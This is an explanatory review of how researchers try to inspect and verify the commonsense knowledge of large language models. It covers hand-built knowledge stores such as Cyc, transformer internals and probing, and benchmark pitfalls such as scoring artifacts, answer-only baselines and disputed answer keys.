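# Whether the commonsense knowledge of large language models can be inspected and verified

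## What is commonsense knowledge, and what would it mean to inspect it inside a language model?

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about objects, events and people that most adults share and seldom state. For example, ice melts in a warm room, a glass dropped on a stone floor will probably break, and someone carrying groceries out of a shop has normally paid for them. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give machines this knowledge since the late 1950s, and for decades their main method was to write it down, statement by statement, in a notation that a program could process.

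Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire commonsense knowledge through training. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and after enough text it can answer everyday questions, though nobody wrote the answers into it. Whatever the model encodes about ice or glass is spread across these unlabelled weights.

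Inspecting a piece of commonsense knowledge means finding what in the model carries it, saying what that stands for, and showing that the model uses it. Verifying the knowledge means checking its content against the world or against people's judgements. The two are easily confused, and both are harder for common sense than for the facts in an encyclopedia.

### How common sense differs from encyclopedic facts

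An encyclopedic fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, concerns a particular named thing and usually has one correct answer. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the colours of an apple, which can be green, red, yellow, white or some shade in between, but not transparent. Knowing an apple's possible colours means knowing a range and its limits, which no single word expresses. This difference affects how researchers can test a model. For the Eiffel Tower, they can measure the probability the model assigns to one word, "Paris". For "People eat ...", the words rice, meat and bread are all good endings, so a model that ranks "rice" first has shown very little about what it treats as edible. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave their models whole statements to judge as true or false. This is a plausibility judgement, which assesses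 whether a described event could happen, and how readily.

Readiness comes in degrees, and on more than one scale. *Joint Reasoning for Multi-Faceted Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) distinguishes four scales, using lions as an example. A property is plausible if it holds for at least some lions at some time (lions drink milk early in life, and some attack humans) and typical if it holds for most lions in most settings (they eat meat, in Africa or in a zoo). It is remarkable if it sets lions apart from closely related animals, and salient if people mention it when asked about lions. Drinking milk ranks high on plausibility and presumably low on salience, so we can't clearly say whether a model "knows that lions drink milk" without choosing a scale. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) also treats plausibility as a matter of degree, and scores methods on how well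 they rank candidate answers rather than how well they sort them into right and wrong.

Almost every commonsense rule also has exceptions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which fails during heart surgery. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that even the rule that each person has a biological mother, who is older than them and a different person, must have an exception, or the line of ancestors would never end.

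Most commonsense knowledge goes unsaid. *A Survey of Knowledge-Intensive NLP with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) includes this in its definition, describing it as knowledge that most people share and speakers assume. Writers don't state that "You have to be awake to eat", one of Lenat's examples, because readers would find it confusing or insulting. This gap between what is true and what people bother to write is known as reporting bias. *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022) concludes from it that learning from text alone will never fully capture what people take for granted. That inference is shaky, because a text can follow a rule without stating it, as many stories do when people wake up before breakfast. Reporting bias still matters for inspection, because a model may have learned a rule that no sentence in its training text states,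 leaving no source sentence to look up.

Researchers also disagree about which statements count as commonsense knowledge. *Vera* (2023), which presents a model that scores commonsense statements from 0 to 1, includes only statements that are objectively correct or incorrect and excludes encyclopedic ones such as "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia." *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses a broader set of 4,407 statements, which includes opinions as well as facts and covers both social and physical matters. Unlike the statements in *Vera*, some of these have no right answer to verify against and can be checked only by whether other people agree with them.

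### Stores that people can read

Cyc, an older project, shows what full inspection would look like. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write common sense into a computer by hand. Its staff state each rule in a formal logic and check whether it is true by default and how general it is. They also file each rule under the contexts where it applies, so that a rule about seeing noses need not hold in total darkness.

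Lenat and Marcus work through one small inference. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The store contains rules that amount to the following in English: people love their children; a daughter is one of a person's children; a first step is a significant accomplishment; learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy; happy people smile; and whoever sees an event knows who did what. In logic the first of these reads

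(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

or, in plain words, every person x loves each y whose parent x is. The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that the person is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. "People love their children" and "a daughter is one of a person's children" give "people love their daughters", and with the situation added, "this person loves this girl". After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must go, and the person is smiling. Since every rule holds only by default, the result is a strong argument and falls short of a proof.

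The chain of steps explains the conclusion, and each rule in it has a record of its source. A critic who thinks parents at such moments are more likely to cry can find the rule about happy people and either add an exception or delete it, after which the conclusion no longer follows. Where one rule fails more often than another, the staff add a statement that it is less likely to hold, rather than inventing a probability for each. Critics can dispute that statement too.

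Two later stores gave up logical power for size and simplicity. One is ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) write each link as a triple such as (dog, HasA, tail), with 36 core relations that include UsedFor, PartOf and CausesDesire. Their release has over 21 million links and 8 million nodes. The total overstates how much commonsense knowledge it holds, since 18.1 million of the links come from Wiktionary, a dictionary, and many of those give facts such as the Czech word for "cold". *Natural Language Processing with Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), a survey, finds that most such stores also mix factual and commonsense material.

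*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is closer to common sense. It collects inferences that paid online workers wrote about 24,313 everyday events taken from stories, books and other texts. For "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the entries include that X wanted to be nice, that Y will feel flattered and that Y will return the compliment. ATOMIC contains 877,108 triples, with nine relations covering such things as intentions, needs, reactions and effects. It can hold several answers to the same question, for example that someone who drinks coffee may have needed to brew it or to buy it.

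Cyc's main weakness was coverage. It took some 2,000 person-years to reach tens of millions of hand-written assertions. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the cost at $200 million and judges that the project failed because the system never reached the point where it would start to learn for itself. General rules can greatly reduce the number of assertions needed. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million rules, and Cyc's staff replaced them all with one rule over the Linnaean classification. But the program must then infer each answer, and inference in such an expressive logic is slow. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's general-purpose prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades, until the team switched it off. More than 1,100 specialised modules now do the reasoning,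 many with their own redundant copies of the knowledge. So even in Cyc, the statement a person reads is different from the machinery that produces the answer, though the printed trace links them.

The other stores were also inflexible. ConceptNet has a single node for every meaning of the word "lead", and ATOMIC has nothing on events outside its list. Sap and colleagues trained small neural networks on ATOMIC's triples and had them continue events that weren't on the list. Human judges accepted just under half of the best network's suggestions, compared with about 86% of the hand-written entries. Networks have improved greatly since 2018, but the tradeoff was already clear then. The network could suggest something about any event, but nobody could inspect it to see why it made a particular suggestion.

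### From words to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and every attempt to look inside one involves the parts of this design. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design with the example of a model that must continue the words "A scared, winged creature".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At this point the list for "creature" carries only what holds of the word in any setting, plus its position in the text. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer). Every layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it:

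x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x).

The running total is called the token's residual stream. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and word position are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations depend on the text.

An attention layer contains many attention heads, components that copy information from earlier word positions to the current one. Each head derives a query vector q from the current token, and a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j from every available position j. It multiplies the query with each key, converts the products into weights a_j that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum Σ a_j v_j to the current stream. Suppose one head has learned to match nouns with their adjectives. At "creature", its query matches the keys of "scared" and "winged", so it copies information from those positions into the stream for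 "creature", which then represents the creature as scared and winged. Beckmann and Queloz use this head as an illustration, though real heads often do several jobs at once.

The MLP layer transforms the information at each word's position separately. It expands the list, passes it through a filter that suppresses weak signals, and compresses it again. In doing so, it can combine information the attention heads have brought together and add associated information that training has stored in its weights. In an idealised network, one could point to a single weight that links "Golden Gate Bridge" to "in San Francisco". In practice, a network packs far more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent one describable thing. These directions overlap, and one neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds of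 them.

After the last block the model converts the final list for "creature" into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

"Fly", "dart", "huddle" and "shriek" get high probabilities, and "stroll", "debate" and "evaporate" get low ones. This difference reflects common sense. A person would explain it by saying that frightened animals flee and that animals with wings flee by air. In Cyc, those would be two lines that anyone could delete. The transformer has no such lines, only weights that affect these probabilities along with many unrelated predictions.

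### Inspecting and verifying

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is the thing outside that it stands for. Researchers use "feature" for both, and confusing the two causes problems. Inspecting a piece of knowledge requires finding a vehicle, determining its content and showing that the model uses it. Verifying that knowledge requires checking whether the content is correct, and studying the vehicle cannot show this.

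Inspection and verification can each succeed without the other. Researchers might find a state in a model that plainly encodes "heavy things always sink" and see it drive the model's answers about ships. They would have inspected the claim successfully, even though it is false. Or a model might judge correctly, thousands of times, which objects fit into which boxes, while nobody can find what in it produces those judgments. ATOMIC shows that readable knowledge is not always correct. Every entry is in plain English, yet when Sap and colleagues had other workers check a sample, they rejected about one entry in seven. The checkers accepted 95% of the entries on how the person in an event would feel, but only 78% of those on what sort of person would do such a thing.

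Verification also needs something that can be true or false. Williams and colleagues take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that talk of features blurs the difference between representing an object or property and representing a whole proposition. The proposition "apples can be transparent" is false, but a state that only represents apples is neither true nor false. Much of what researchers find in models represents objects or properties, and how models combine these into propositions is an open question. It is also an open question what attitude a model takes to a proposition, such as whether it treats the proposition as true. A model continuing a fairy tale in which glass slippers hold a dancer's weight must encode this without treating it as true of real footwear.

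### Five kinds of evidence

Claims about what a model encodes rest on five kinds of evidence: reliable behaviour, a property that can be read from activations, a causal effect when someone changes those activations, selectivity, and coverage. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief and hold that a state meets them by degrees. It seems right to treat all five kinds of evidence the same way, since each can be strong or weak.

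Behavioural evidence comes first because it shows that there is something to explain. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, study the gap between impossible events and merely unlikely ones, which a model with real knowledge of events should distinguish consistently. A single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus got ChatGPT to state that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, but when they then asked whether Romeo dies during it, ChatGPT replied that there was no way to know. Even perfectly consistent answers would not show how a model produces them, since many different procedures can yield the same answers. Williams and colleagues nonetheless warn against treating behavioural evidence as inferior to internal evidence, because the cases where a model fails and the pattern of its mistakes can rule out some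 of those procedures before anyone looks inside the network.

Activations offer a more direct view. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read some property from them. In 2023, two groups using different probing methods reported that they could tell from a model's activations whether a statement given to it was true. One group described this as extracting the model's internal belief. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes did not work well on new kinds of statement, and that a model may not use the information a probe finds, just as rust is good evidence of a car's age but plays no part in how the engine runs.

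Showing that a model uses a feature requires intervening on that feature. The best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz describe at length, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached full strength only for that bridge, which is evidence against a broader interpretation such as "famous landmark". When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature can therefore drive the model's output. But because the setting was so far above the normal range, the experiment is less informative about what the feature contributes at ordinary strength. It also doesn't show where the model encodes any particular statement about bridges.

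An intervention should also be selective, meaning that it changes the target belief and what follows from it but nothing else. Gupta and colleagues built a test set for this to accompany a method that corrects a model's plausibility judgements by altering some of its weights. If an edit makes the model judge "Soil absorbs oil" to be true, the model should also accept "Dirt soaks up oil" and "Soil absorbs grease", along with the supporting claim that soil is porous. Its judgements of "Rocks absorb oil" and "Soil absorbs fire" should not change.

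This is a far better test than one corrected answer, but the scoring leaves gaps. Neighbouring statements count as unharmed if the model's verdicts on them stay the same, even if those verdicts were already wrong. A supporting thought counts in the edit's favour if the model marks it true afterwards, even if it did so before. Someone must also decide which statements follow from which, and those decisions can be disputed. For example, the set labels "Furnishings make noise" false, although some chairs creak. An edit can therefore score perfectly on selectivity and still spread a mistake through the model.

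Coverage is how much of the model's behaviour an account predicts on new cases. Suppose researchers claim that a model judges whether a material absorbs oil using one direction that represents porosity. They could take several hundred materials that weren't used to find the direction, such as felt, slate and cork, predict each verdict from the activations alone, and count the correct predictions. The new cases should not be near copies of the ones used to find the direction. When Sap and colleagues divided ATOMIC into training and test events, they kept all events with the same first two content words on the same side, so that a network could not do well on a test event by having seen a near copy in training.

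Many accounts will probably do well on the other kinds of evidence and poorly on this one. Beckmann and Queloz conclude from the research so far that models use different kinds of mechanisms in parallel, with memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb working alongside more general structures. The porosity direction could therefore be real but determine only a third of the verdicts, while memorised phrases about sponges and paper towels determine the rest.

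Even a high score would not show that a description of the network is the only correct one. Methods that break activations into features produce different numbers of features, at different levels of detail, depending on settings the experimenter chooses. Williams and colleagues doubt that any single breakdown is the correct one, and propose judging breakdowns by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On that view, two teams could divide the same model differently and both be right, as long as each account predicts what the model does next.

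## How much can tests of behaviour show?

In a behavioural test, researchers give the model a text, record its answer or the probabilities it assigns to several possible answers, and compare the result with what people say. They do not examine the model's internal workings. But a model can often reach the right answer without the knowledge the question was meant to test, and much of the research since 2018 has tried to find out how often this happens.

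### Pronouns, endings and sentence pairs

The best-known early test is the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2011, a set of 273 short texts that each contain an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" could grammatically refer to either object. Someone who knows that a thing must be smaller than its container picks the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the suitcase the right answer, so a program that always picks the trophy gets one of the two versions wrong. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the designers wanted items that people would find easy but nobody could solve by counting words on the web.

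Early programs failed the challenge, but by 2019 large transformers were scoring over 90%. Many researchers doubted that this showed common sense. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already reported that accuracy dropped when the positions of the two candidates were swapped wherever the text allowed it. WinoGrande, a 2019 replacement, has about 44,000 items with a blank in place of the pronoun. Its makers used an algorithm to reduce the word associations that a program could exploit. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model of the time scored 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

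In most other tests the model chooses among written answers. CommonsenseQA offers five per question and draws its questions from ConceptNet, according to *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022). An invented example in the same style is "Where would you keep spare blankets?", with the options cupboard, oven, mailbox, sink and car park. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020), the language model RoBERTa answered 45% of the questions correctly without training on the task and 78.5% after it. Always choosing the most frequent option gave 21%.

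*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives sample items from three more tests, including Social IQa and PIQA. Social IQa covers social situations. In one item, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the model must describe Tracy as giving, selfish or very generous. The answer key gives "very generous", but "giving" fits almost as well, and people often disagree about such labels. PIQA covers physical tasks and offers two methods for each. For making Halloween lanterns, the correct method is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each, which would be unsafe with plastic bottles.

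HellaSwag gives a model the start of a scene and asks it to choose among four endings. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again", and the wrong ones include getting into a bathtub with the dog. *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that people scored 88% on the test it replaced, SWAG, while models scored under 60% until the language model BERT passed 86%. To make the new test harder, its makers generated wrong endings with an early GPT model and kept those that fooled models but seemed absurd to people. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) observe that all the wrong endings to the dog story could still happen. A model can therefore get this item right by picking the most typical ending, without being able to recognise an impossible one.

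Minimal pairs address that more directly. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it a question, and count the model correct if the sensible sentence is more probable.

### From probabilities to answers

The usual score for a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

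S = Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}).

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. It depends on many things besides whether the sentence makes sense, including its length. Every probability is below one, so every logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the total. An answer of three tokens with probability 0.2 each scores −4.8, and one of six tokens with probability 0.3 each scores −7.2, so the shorter answer scores higher. Many researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, which gives −1.6 and −1.2, and the longer answer then scores higher. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this correction tends to favour longer answers, because later tokens have more context before them and are easier to predict.

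Rare words distort the score even more. Suppose a model gives "teacher" a chance of one in a thousand after "The", and "milliner" one in a million. The milliner's sentence then starts 6.9 points behind, and its total may stay lower however sensible the rest of it is. Kauf and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the scores of sentences with those of their reversed versions. If the scores depended mainly on whether a sentence made sense, a high score for one version should go with a low score for the other. Human ratings of teacher-and-laptop sentences showed a weak negative correlation of −0.29, but the five models' correlations, across this and a second type of sentence, ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. So the models' scores depended mostly on which words were in the sentence, and only slightly on who did what to whom.

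Comparing two sentences made of the same words removes most of this problem. Winograd items allow a similar trick. The researcher puts each candidate in place of the pronoun and compares the probability of the words that follow it, here "is too big" after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase". The scored words are identical, so their length and rarity cancel out. Multiple-choice answers have no such protection. For them, one remedy is to subtract the score that the answer y gets with no question x in front of it:

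log p(y | x) − log p(y).

What remains is how much the question raises the answer's probability.

These choices can greatly affect results. Hoffmann and colleagues tested one model of 7 billion weights under different scoring rules and question formats. Its accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, but varied by only 2.3 points on WinoGrande. The model's knowledge was the same throughout. A ten-point difference between two published HellaSwag scores may therefore not reflect any difference in common sense unless both teams scored the test the same way.

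### Answering without the question

A simple way to check a multiple-choice test is to hide the question. If the answer options contain no hints, the model should do no better than guessing. Hoffmann and colleagues ran this check on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) ran it on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

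| Test | Guessing | Gopher | Gopher, question hidden | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 12B, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.1 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Global PIQA (English part) | 50 | – | – | 84.6 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 71.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 49.8 |
| Social IQa | 33 | 50.2 | 36.3 | – | – |

Developers still report HellaSwag for open models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Gemma 3 12B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so its scores don't show the limits of current systems. Its low WinoGrande score is probably also partly due to the scoring method, since Gevers and colleagues got 74% from the older, smaller Gemma 2 9B.

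On PIQA, both models do nearly as well without the question as with it. WinoGrande and Social IQa are much better tests in this respect, because hiding the text reduces the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing. Larger models are also better at picking the right answer from the options alone. Between the Gopher models with 44 million and 280 billion weights, the HellaSwag score rose by 51 points with the question shown and by 31 with it hidden. For this reason, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the two scores. Gemma 3 12B and Gopher have the same HellaSwag score with the question shown, but showing the question adds only 15 points for Gemma, compared with 22 for Gopher.

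The same team extrapolated from the Gopher family that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion weights to match people on HellaSwag, and over 100 trillion on the other three tests. Size alone was evidently a poor basis for the forecast, since Gemma 3 12B equals Gopher's HellaSwag score and beats its PIQA score with less than a twentieth of the weights.

Flaws in the wrong endings can help models answer a question they haven't seen. Chizhov and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for faults in all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, and had people check a sample of its verdicts. It found grammar or spelling mistakes among the wrong endings in 69% of questions and utterly implausible wording in 85%. One wrong ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In 8% of questions, more than one ending was right. Length also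 helped a small Llama model, which scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.

The audit also found that, on average, a model kept 68% of its choices when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question did not decide those choices. This is somewhat too strong, because a model can choose the same ending for different reasons with and without the question. Qwen 2.5 32B kept 71% of its choices, but on another 24% of questions it was right only when the question was included. The models kept many wrong choices as well as right ones, so they probably had not simply memorised the answer key.

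A model that scores well with the question hidden may still have some commonsense knowledge, since rejecting an absurd ending may take some knowledge of car seats, or at least of how people write about them. But the check does show that the test fails to measure what its makers intended, which was whether a model can work out what follows from a given situation.

### Rewording and leaked items

Models learn from web text, which includes some test items. Gevers and colleagues cite a count in which 58% of the Winograd items appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. A model that has seen an item may recall the answer, so the obvious control is to reword the item.

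Gevers and colleagues had five language models rephrase each sentence in the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank came last. They chose the best version of each by hand, corrected 433 of the chosen versions and dropped 82 items as faulty. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the new versions, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B's from 69% to 58%. The fall was steeper on a sample of 100 original Winograd items, from 88% to 66% for Llama 2 70B.

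Leakage of test items into the training data explains little of the WinoGrande result. The Pythia models' training text is public and contains none of the validation items, yet the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 63% to 52%, close to chance. RedPajama contains 22 of the items, mostly from research papers that quoted them as examples. Models trained on it did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest.

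Gevers and colleagues suggest that models rely on quirks of the original sentences. But the scoring rule changed along with the wording, so the drop may come from either, as they partly acknowledge. In the original items they scored the words after the blank, which are the same for both candidates. In the new items the blank comes at the end, so they scored the candidates themselves, and a common or short name can score higher than a rare or long one regardless of sense. Some of the new sentences may also be awkward, since only 85 of a sample of 100 were accepted by all three annotators. A cleaner experiment would reword the items and keep the blank in the middle.

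### Impossible, unlikely and off-topic

Minimal pairs give researchers tighter control because they can choose what differs. Kauf and colleagues built their main set by swapping the doer and the receiver of an action. In 128 pairs a person acts on a thing, so the swap mostly produces something impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher. In another 129 pairs both parties are people or animals, and the swap produces something that is only unlikely, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny". They tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), and collected about 23 human ratings per sentence.

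The models preferred the possible event in 93% to 98% of the first group of pairs, where people scored 100%, and the likelier event in 74% to 84% of the second, where people scored 95%. The perfect human score is partly due to the team keeping only raters who rated the possible sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. The team applied no such filter to the unlikely events, where the models fell further behind. Some of the models' errors there are understandable, since people also find a prodigy surprising a relative almost as likely as the reverse. But most of the models also preferred the tour guide chasing the lion to the lion chasing the tour guide.

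The models' scores depend more on word choice than they should. When the team turned sentences from active to passive, the models' scores for the two forms correlated at 0.79 or higher. When it replaced the words with near-synonyms, changing "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The instructor purchased the computer", the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.56, compared with 0.90 for human ratings.

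Exchanging two words keeps the topic of a sentence the same, so a preference for on-topic words can't help or hurt a model on these pairs. To test the effect of topic, Michaelov and colleagues took 154 English sentence frames, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...", and completed each with five different words in turn. The typical discoverer is a doctor. A patient or a guest could conceivably discover a cure, but medication and stamps can't. Of those four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic. The table shows how often Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one.

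| Possible ending | Against an impossible on-topic ending ("medication") | Against an impossible off-topic ending ("stamp") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ("doctor") | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Unusual, on-topic ("patient") | 71.0% | 96.1% |
| Unusual, off-topic ("guest") | 28.4% | 74.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 28% means that the model consistently prefers the impossible sentence. The pattern across the table suggests that it does so because it favours words that suit the topic. All 35 models in the main experiment scored at or below chance on the hardest comparison, and those trained on Mandarin also did so on 57 Mandarin pairs. Greater size didn't help; the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, scored 29.7%. Word frequency also had a strong influence, but the effect of topic remained after the team controlled for frequency.

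Language models predict text, and a text about curing a disease is more likely to mention medication than an unexplained guest, so we shouldn't conclude that these models take medication to be capable of research. Readers show a similar tendency. In an earlier experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe, people read about a visitor who got into an art museum after waiting in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush". The two words make equally little sense there, but readers were better prepared for "painting". Their own study tested only base models, which have had no training to answer questions, and only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can. A modern assistant would probably say at once that medication can't discover a cure. The result counts against using sentence probability to measure plausibility, but a model's activations may well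 encode a distinction that this measure misses.

Another design keeps the scored text the same and changes the context before it. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, tested whether models can match a target text to the context that makes it plausible. An item might pair the sentence "The ball is now on Mia's right" with two contexts. Mia starts out facing the ball in both, then turns left in one and right in the other. The sentence makes sense only if she turns left. Researchers can compare the sentence's probability after each context, and its length and rarity affect both probabilities equally. The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains of basic knowledge. The team tested 20 open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights and gathered 12,480 human measurements for comparison. Every model did worse overall than people, and results differed greatly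 between domains, so an average score leaves out much about which parts of common sense a model lacks.

### Do a model's answers fit together?

All these tests score each item separately. Someone who knows that football is tiring, and that tired people want to rest, should also be able to infer that a player will want to rest after a match. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test, CoCo, to check such connections. It has 39,000 sets of questions that a program generated from ATOMIC.

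One type of question set tests for a single entry, for example that a person who has played football feels tired. A second type tests for the same entry in more general terms, with "tiring events" in place of football. The third type chains entries together, so that the model must choose, for example, what a person wants to do after feeling the effect of playing football. The model also answers a separate question for each link in the chain. Every question has five options.

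GPT-4o answered 79.8% of the single-entry questions and 65.2% of the combined ones correctly, compared with 90.5% and 87.8% for people. Li and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o got every link right, it got the combined question right 75.1% of the time. When it got the combined question right, it got every link right only 49.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for people.

Those figures imply that GPT-4o still got the combined question right about 58% of the time when it had at least one link wrong. Getting every link right helped, since accuracy was then 75%, but the model often reached the expected answer without doing so.

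Flawed questions explain some of this gap. In the sample item on the effect of playing football, the correct answer is "feel tired", but "feel happy" and "get hurt" are marked wrong, though both are plausible. In the combined question about what the player wants, only two of the five options mention wanting anything, so a model can rule out the other three on grammar. It then has to choose between resting and eating, and a player might plausibly want either. One member of the team scored 87% on a sample of 100 questions. Errors in ATOMIC also carry over into the test. Li and colleagues also found cases where a model reached the right answer by a sensible route that the key did not include. Even so, people were far more consistent than any of the seven models on the same material, so bad questions can't account for the whole gap.

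Prompting also affected accuracy. When the team told GPT-4o to identify the main event and recall relevant knowledge before answering, its score on combined questions with every link right rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. In those extra cases, the model had the knowledge but had failed to apply it when asked directly.

### What failing and passing establish

One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because the cause could be the scoring rule, a rare word, a poor answer key or a prompt that didn't let the model work through the problem. If the model keeps failing when researchers vary all of these, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the knowledge or can't use it. Tests of behaviour can't always distinguish between these two, but the difference hardly matters to anyone relying on the answers.

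Instability is easier to demonstrate because researchers don't need an answer key. If a model judges that a teacher is more likely to buy a laptop than a laptop is to buy a teacher, but judges the opposite for an instructor and a computer, at least one of the judgments is wrong. Researchers can apply the same check to opinions, customs and other matters on which people disagree.

A right answer is harder to interpret. Pythia 6.9B prefers the doctor to the stamp 99% of the time, but it would do so whether it checked who is capable of discovering a cure or only followed the topic. These two procedures give different answers only when the cues conflict, and researchers needed a specially built set of sentences to show how much the model depends on topic. Each new set can rule out only the shortcuts its designers thought of. If a model correctly resolves both versions of the trophy and suitcase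 sentence, in new words and with unfamiliar objects, it can't be relying on memory of that one sentence. It might be comparing the sizes of the objects, or it might have learned from many sentences about packing that "too big" usually describes whatever is going in. Those two procedures can give the same answers, and so get the same score, on thousands of ordinary items.

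## Whose judgement settles whether a commonsense belief is correct?

Most commonsense tests check a model's answers against a key that comes from the test's designers or from the votes of a few paid workers. A score of 90% means that the model agrees with whoever made the key on 90% of the questions. How well that score measures commonsense knowledge depends on how many other people would agree with the key.

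### How often people reject the answer key

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, by Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, cites audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of a test's labels. That figure comes from *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, by Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), who took 30 random items from each of ten tests and had 240 people rate the answers on a sliding scale. On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the answer key. On 80 of the 300 items (26.7%), fewer than half did. One item is about why Jan, who is scared of robbers, searches the house. Most people found all three answers very likely, but only "Was afraid of criminals" counts as correct.

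This result doesn't carry over to common sense in general. The ten tests lean heavily towards social and moral matters, and some, such as spotting dark humour, are barely about common sense. On items with three or four options, the key's answer can be the most popular one and still get less than half the votes, so "contradicted" is sometimes too strong. A later version of the paper gives separate agreement figures for nine of the tests, ranging from 45% on whether a remark is supportive to 88% on simple ethical questions, with Social IQa at 68%.

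In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 to 5, and nobody saw two answers to the same question. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating was not the one in the answer key. For example, one question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing well. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the answer in the key.

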